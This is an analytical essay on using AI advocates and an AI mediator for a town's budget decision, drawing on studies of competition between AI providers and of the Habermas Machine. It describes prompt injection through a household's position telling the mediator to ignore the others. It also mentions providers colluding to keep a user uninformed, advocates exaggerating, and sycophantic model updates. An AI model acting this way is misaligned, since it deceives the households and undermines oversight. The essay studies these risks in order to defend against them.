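Besides making the same mistakes, advocates can have the wrong goals. Having several advocates may help with this second problem, even if every one of them is biased. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove this under certain conditions in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. An earlier version appeared at NeurIPS in 2025 as *Alignment via Competition*.

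In their model, a user has to choose an action without knowing all the facts. Several AI providers know more than she does, and each wants her to choose whatever suits the provider. Each provider first commits to a rule for how its AI will talk to her. Knowing these rules, she talks to the AIs, updates her beliefs and acts.

The main condition is that some weighted average of the providers' interests comes close to the user's own:

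|w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c − u| ≤ ε

Here u is the value of an outcome to the user, on a scale from 0 to 1, and U₁, U₂ and so on are its values to the providers. The weights w are nonnegative and add up to 1, c is a constant, and ε is the largest gap allowed for any action in any situation. No single provider's values have to be close to the user's.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose AI advisers each favor one drug company's products. With invented numbers for two companies, it could look like this:

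| Treatment | Value to the patient | Value to A's model | Value to B's model | Average of the models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Drug B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The biases cancel out, so the average matches the patient's interests exactly and ε is 0. Suppose the doctor prescribes drug B because she lacks information. Company A would gain if she learned the truth, so it has a reason to switch to a model that tells her. A situation in which she chooses badly therefore can't be a Nash equilibrium, where no provider can gain by changing only its own rule. In the general proof, too, if the user is doing badly, so is the weighted average of the providers, and at least one of them would gain by informing her fully.

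The paper has three main results:

- If a perfectly aligned model could teach the user her best action, then in every equilibrium she does at most 2ε worse than she would with that model.
- A similar guarantee, with some extra error, holds for a user who reports her beliefs honestly and usually, but not always, picks the option that looks best. It requires that what she knows and what the AIs know overlap in a certain way.
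- If she tests all the AIs and then uses only the best one, she again does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned model, however much or little such a model could teach her.

This works only if the providers respond to one another. In another of the paper's examples, a prosecutor and a defense lawyer advise a judge, and two thirds of defendants are guilty. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defense lawyer presents half of the guilty defendants as innocent, and the judge acquits them. A prosecutor who took the defense into account would do better to reveal who was guilty.

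### What did the experiments test?

Most of the experiments tested whether the condition is realistic. Collina and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate 1,000 ethical scenarios and treated its ratings as the user's values. They reworded its instructions 100 times to create 100 imperfect copies. The best weighted combination of the copies had about 52% less error than the best single copy. For movie ratings, with real viewers' average scores as the target, the reduction was 71%. That improvement depended on the weights, since a plain average of the models did worse on the movies than the best single model. In a third test, combinations of models matched real people's answers to opinion surveys better than any one model did.

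These results are encouraging but do not show that the condition holds. The researchers measured average error, whereas ε is the largest gap. A combination can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about one important choice. The ethics test was also fairly easy, because the copies were variations of the model that set the target.

The researchers also computed the equilibria of small simulated markets with up to six providers. The user never did worse than the theory predicted and usually did better.

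### When does the condition fail?

The condition fails when all the providers are biased in the same direction. Suppose the doctor's best option is to prescribe nothing, which is worth 0.6 to the patient, while either drug is worth 0.5. If every company profits whenever she prescribes any drug, each model might add 0.2 to the value of both. Every model, and every weighted average of them, then values either drug at 0.7 and prescribing nothing at 0.6. The smallest possible ε is 0.1, so the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.2, and prescribing a drug loses only 0.1. Adding another drug company wouldn't help, but adding an adviser with no stake in drug sales might.

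If every company trains its models on feedback from people who have never lived on a flood plain, all nine advocates might underrate the danger to Mill Street. Correlated errors are a warning sign of this, because models that learn the same mistakes may also learn the same biases.

The guarantee also assumes that providers act separately. In equilibrium, no provider can gain by changing its rule alone, but several might gain by agreeing to keep the user uninformed. The guarantee also requires the user to understand how each AI behaves, or at least to be able to tell which serves her best. In Anthropic's market, people with weaker agents may not have noticed that they were doing worse.

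Finally, the theorems concern one user who makes the final choice. Competition might help each household get an honest adviser, but it can't settle what the town should do when one household wants $1 million and another wants $9 million.

### Which parts stay central?

Even nine excellent advocates depend on parts that they share.

| Shared part | What a fault could do | Would several AI providers help? |
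| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | Give every advocate built on it the same error or bias | Yes, as far as their models really differ |
| Platform | Lose, delay or alter the advocates' messages | No |
| Identity system | Admit fake advocates or shut out real households | No |
| Aggregation rule | Turn accurate reports into a bad decision | No |

If the platform, the identity system and the software that counts the reports each fail independently in 1% of decisions, at least one of them fails in about 3% of decisions, however many advocates the town has.

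A single-model design also needs an identity check and some way to weigh the households' statements. But it does not need a platform for advocates to talk to one another, because the model only has to collect nine statements. Moltbook's exposed database shows how much can depend on such a platform.

### What would several providers fix?

Using several companies' models protects the town best against faults that begin inside one company, such as the update that made GPT-4o flatter people or the edit to Grok's instructions. When a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, a town that ran all nine advocates on that model would have lost all of them, but only three if three providers had each served three households.

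A bad update that changes what three advocates report can do more damage than losing them, which is easy to notice. If all three reported $10 million, the median could rise to $8 million, just as if an attacker had captured them, but only if the provider serves three households that want $4 million or less. If it serves the households that want $6 million, $8 million and $9 million, the median would not change. The town should therefore avoid having one provider serve most of the households on the same side of the median.

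The town may not be able to ensure that its nine households use models from different providers if they choose for themselves. If five of them pick the same popular provider, that company's model can set any budget by itself, and the town has a single point of failure again.

Different company names also don't guarantee different models. Developers often train a new model on the outputs of an existing one, a practice called distillation. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* that models distilled from a common teacher are, as a group, less robust to attack than the models they came from. The town could ask providers which models theirs were distilled from, and test candidates on past flood decisions to see which ones fail on the same cases.

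It could also keep a backup that doesn't depend on any model. If each household writes its figure on paper before the talks begin, a clerk can find the median of the nine numbers by hand when the platform fails or the advocates' result looks wrong.

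## Does adding a mediator reduce the costs?

Nine numbers are enough to find a median, but a flood wall also needs a route, a schedule and a plan for the streets it blocks. In a hybrid design, advocates still speak for their households, while the mediator writes a proposal that must cover all of this and be acceptable to most households.

### A hybrid decision, step by step

Each advocate interviews its household and submits a written position, which the household signs. The mediator reads all nine positions and drafts several proposals. The advocates privately criticize and rank the drafts, the mediator revises them, and the advocates rank the new versions. Ordinary software then applies a voting rule the town set in advance. Each household has a week to object to the winning draft before the town council decides whether to approve it.

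| Step | What the town logs | Who can stop the process |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positions | The interview (sealed), the signed position, the advocate's model version | The household, by refusing to sign |
| Drafting | The mediator's instructions and model version, everything it read, every draft it wrote | The clerk who runs the software, if a position is missing or the instructions have changed |
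| Criticism and ranking | Each critique, each ranking, each change to a draft | A household, by recalling its advocate |
| Count | The final rankings and the voting rule | Anyone who recounts and gets a different winner |
| Objections | Each objection and the written answer | A household, if the winning draft breaks a condition in its signed position |
| Approval | The council's vote and its reasons | The council, by rejecting the draft or sending it back |

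The advocates also need a rule for when to consult their households. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, argues that an agent needs a way to recognize ambiguous or high-stakes choices that it should refer to the person it represents. In a simple version, each household lists a few conditions in its position, such as keeping the trees by the river, and its advocate must ask the household before supporting a draft that breaks one.

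Nobody seems to have tested this whole sequence, but the drafting, criticism and ranking steps follow a system that thousands of people have tried.

### The Habermas Machine

That system is the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 adults in the UK. The participants were people speaking for themselves, not AI advocates. They mostly worked in groups of about five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

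Each person privately wrote a short opinion. One language model then wrote 16 candidate statements for the group, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. Software combined the predicted rankings with the Schulze method, which Habermolt also uses, to pick a winner. The machine repeated this to produce several winners, which the participants ranked themselves. They privately criticized their favorite, and the machine wrote revised statements for another vote. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

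To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers trained one randomly chosen member of each of 75 groups to mediate and offered them a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over trained amateurs. The study didn't test professional mediators. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarized the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

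People preferred the revised statements to the first ones in 64% to 68% of choices, so the criticism helped. Groups also became less evenly divided. The gap between the shares of members on each side of a question grew by about 8 percentage points, but it didn't change when people only read one another's opinions. Opinions moved similarly in rounds that the human mediator won, so the cause may be private mediation in general rather than the AI in particular.

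They also estimated how much weight the statements gave to each side. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Levels of endorsement and the rise in agreement were similar in a representative UK sample of 200 people. But none of these groups had to act on its statement or pay for the result, as the nine households would.

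### The 2026 reassessment

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) returned to the system in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, paying more attention to what could go wrong. Their Google DeepMind team includes several of the people who built the system.

They treat fairness in writing the candidates, in predicting the rankings and in counting them as three separate problems. Counting is the easiest to check because it follows a fixed rule. The predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain their views. The original machine removed exact duplicates but did nothing else to make its candidates diverse, so some people might not find their view in any of them.

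In a hybrid, the advocates' own rankings would replace the predicted ones. This matters because the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the machine to people's support for its statements. But an advocate's ranking is still a prediction of what its household would prefer. It may be more accurate if the advocate draws on a long interview instead of a paragraph, and less accurate if the advocate relies on its model's opinions instead.

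Another problem is that when a mediator summarizes 1,000 opinions, a reader can't easily tell whether the summary includes opinions nobody expressed. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding a common statement at each table, and then merging the statements ten at a time. This produces 111 statements, each based on only ten texts, so a person could check any of them. But it could also erase a minority view that is spread thinly. If 100 residents share a concern and one of them sits at each table, the concern might be left out of every table's statement and never reach the merged ones.

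The reassessment also warns that the machine assumes people are sincere, and that those who use it repeatedly might learn to manipulate it. The reassessment treats the machine's statements as proposals for people to accept or reject, and leaves open who should train and run such a system.

### Experiments with agents

Anthis and colleagues' budget experiment comes closest to directly testing advocates with a mediator against a single model. Participants were more satisfied with the mediated advocates than with the single model. But the experiment had no version with the same advocates and no mediator, so it can't show how much the mediator contributed.

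In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) built agents to represent Swiss lawmakers, based on their votes and speeches from 2003 to 2023. A mediator drafted a statement for each party, the lawmaker agents criticized it, and the mediator revised it. On twelve proposals that went to a popular vote, the statements often covered more of the party's internal views than its official press releases did, mainly for left and center parties. Press releases are a weak comparison, because they are meant to make a party look united. A single model that read the same records might have done as well.

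*On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which three agents deliberated without a mediator, each representing a different staff role at an invented clinic. The agents rated the importance of patients' waiting time, doctors' idle time and overtime, then revised their ratings over three rounds. Discussion could erase or even reverse the differences between the roles. The differences survived when a formula instead moved each rating 35% of the way toward the average in each round, but this was almost guaranteed because the formula shrinks differences without changing their order. The agents also ran on a very small model. Still, the result is a good reason to record each advocate's position before it sees anyone else's.

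In *Fair Agents*, Forster, Müllner and colleagues (2026) propose replacing negotiation with voting. In their design for travel recommendations, separate agents represent travelers, businesses and others, such as local communities. Each agent submits a ranked list, and a voting rule combines the lists. They haven't tested the design, but they discuss two experiments on related ones. Banerjee and colleagues combined negotiation with voting and found that the choice of voting rule strongly affected how often the system made things up. Uchoa and colleagues found that an AI mediator can favor marginalized groups, while a voting rule tends to favor the greatest overall benefit, but they tested only one voting rule.

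Negotiation can also be used to train a single model. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model argue over 1,100 invented dilemmas. The copies had opposed goals, such as cutting costs and improving quality. If they agreed within seven rounds, they earned up to 5 points for how well their solution served the researchers' alignment goal. If they didn't, they earned nothing.

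The researchers compared this model with one they had trained toward the same goal without negotiation. An AI judge preferred the negotiation-trained model's solutions to new conflicts 68% or 73% of the time, depending on how the models generated text. On open-ended questions, where the judge considered only the alignment goal, the negotiation-trained model won 38% or 40% of the time. The new conflicts resembled the negotiation-trained model's training tasks, and no humans judged the results.

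This training might suit a mediator or a town's single model. It seems risky for an advocate, because a model rewarded only when it reaches a deal learns not to hold out on its household's behalf. The researchers note that quick agreement may be premature compromise.

### How a mediator can steer an honest vote

A mediator that chooses the options can change the result even if every advocate votes honestly. If each of the nine households prefers the amount closest to its ideal, $4 million wins when every amount is available.

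| Options the mediator offers | Winner | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $4 million or $6 million | $4 million | 5 to 3, with one household indifferent |
| $6 million or $8 million | $6 million | 7 to 2 |
| $7 million or no wall | $7 million | 5 to 4 |

Someone who checked only the votes in the second row would see a landslide for $6 million and find nothing wrong, although a majority would have chosen $4 million over it.

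The wording of a draft can also steer a vote. One draft might call a $4 million wall "affordable" and another "the option that leaves Mill Street exposed", and both would be true. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* reports that two of the Habermas Machine's builders acknowledged that a mediator can unintentionally favor some views, often because of biases in its training data.

Some critics think the design itself is slanted. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* objects that the builders treated agreement as success before anyone had taken part. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a similar argument by Palomo Hernández, that a mediator's goal, training data and voting rule all reflect a particular idea of what deliberation is for. The builders reply that a group statement can record a disagreement instead of hiding it. It can, but rewarding a mediator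 for endorsement gives it an incentive to leave out whatever people are likely to reject.

People may also trust a mediator for the wrong reasons. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'* summarizes a concern raised by the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg that participants in the 2024 study may have seen the machine as objective because they misunderstood design choices such as how it ranked statements.

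### What happens to each cost?

A mediator does little to make advocates more faithful. It gives each household a concrete draft to check, which is easier than reading 36 conversations, but it also adds a second step where a household's view can be left out. In Jarrett and colleagues' experiment, the mediator seemed to disregard unusual critiques, so even a faithful advocate might be ignored.

A mediator may make exaggeration harder to plan, because advocates can't easily predict how their statements will change a draft. But exaggeration might still work. The Habermas Machine's revised statements gave minority opinions about a quarter more weight than their share of the group. The extra weight may be a fair response to criticism, but an advocate that noticed the pattern could complain about every draft to gain influence.

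A mediator helps most against collusion. If advocates can message only the mediator, they have no private channel for arranging a bribe. This depends on the software keeping them apart, which it failed to do with OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Adding a mediator also shifts some of the risk to its operator, whom a construction company could approach instead of an advocate.

The mediator should also reduce the drift from agents talking among themselves, as long as they submit their positions separately. But if the mediator's training rewards agreement, it may push all the agents in the same direction.

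An auditor gets one record with nine channels and can see which drafts came before and after each critique. The auditor may still not know why the mediator dropped a household's request, but can test possible reasons by rerunning the drafting step without that request. This takes much less work than rerunning a negotiation among nine advocates.

Responsibility becomes clearer if the town names the mediator's operator and makes the council answer for the result, though the operator and the council could still blame each other. The council also needs to see the rejected drafts and the objections, because it can't know what it is approving from the winning draft alone.

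Adding a mediator makes security worse in one respect. If an attacker has an independent 2% chance of capturing each of the nine advocates and the mediator, the chance of capturing at least one rises from 16.6% to 18.3%. The problem is worse than this small increase suggests, because the mediator reads everything and writes every option. An attacker may not need to break in. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, so one household's position could contain an instruction for the mediator to ignore the others. Gudiño-Rosero simulated such attacks on AI-mediated deliberation and found it vulnerable, though success depended on the balance of opinion and the attacker's rhetoric.

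The mediator therefore brings back a single point of failure, but a less dangerous one than a model that makes the decision itself. The damage a faulty or captured mediator can do depends on the rules around it. If it can make the town choose between $7 million and nothing, it can add $3 million to the budget, but if any advocate can put $4 million on the ballot, honest voting will still produce $4 million.

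### Which remedies work best?

One remedy is to use several mediators. In *CoopEval* (2026), a set of tests of cooperation between AI agents, each player proposes a mediator and the players vote for every one they approve of. Those mediators follow a short rule that every player can read, but nobody in the town could predict a language model's drafts from its instructions. The town could instead let mediators from three companies submit drafts for the same vote. This would help if one mediator left out a popular option, but less if training led all three to miss the same one. It would also give three companies access to the households' positions.

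A fixed voting rule stops the mediator from choosing the winner, but the mediator can still choose which drafts go to a vote, so the town should let every advocate add a draft of its own. This takes little effort and removes the mediator's advantage in the example above. It works less well for a long plan with many parts, where there may be no draft that beats all the others and small changes in wording can matter. There may also be too many drafts to compare. *Habermolt* points to work by Fish and colleagues on choosing a short list of statements that represents a group's opinions proportionally. Under such a rule, three like-minded households out of nine could claim one of three places on the ballot.

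Voting also can't protect Mill Street from an honest majority, even if the mediator drafts a better proposal. Any minimum protection for each street still has to be in the rules before drafting begins.

Publishing the drafts helps only if people read them, but those who do can see which options the mediator discarded and how it changed the wording. The town should also publish the mediator's instructions and have someone independent confirm that the mediator used them, since Grok's published prompts did not include the line that xAI later blamed. The town should remove confidential details from the positions and release the advocates' rankings only after the vote, so that nobody can use them to bargain.

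A right of appeal to a person can catch harms that nobody thought to write a rule about. If the winning draft sends construction trucks past a sick child's bedroom, the family can tell an official, even if neither its advocate nor the mediator treated this as important. The official needs access to the log and the power to suspend the result, or the appeal is only a formality. Hearing appeals from nine households might take an afternoon. If 5% of the people in a 10,000-person consultation appealed and each case took half an hour, the official would need 250 hours, so the town would have to budget for staff before inviting that many people.
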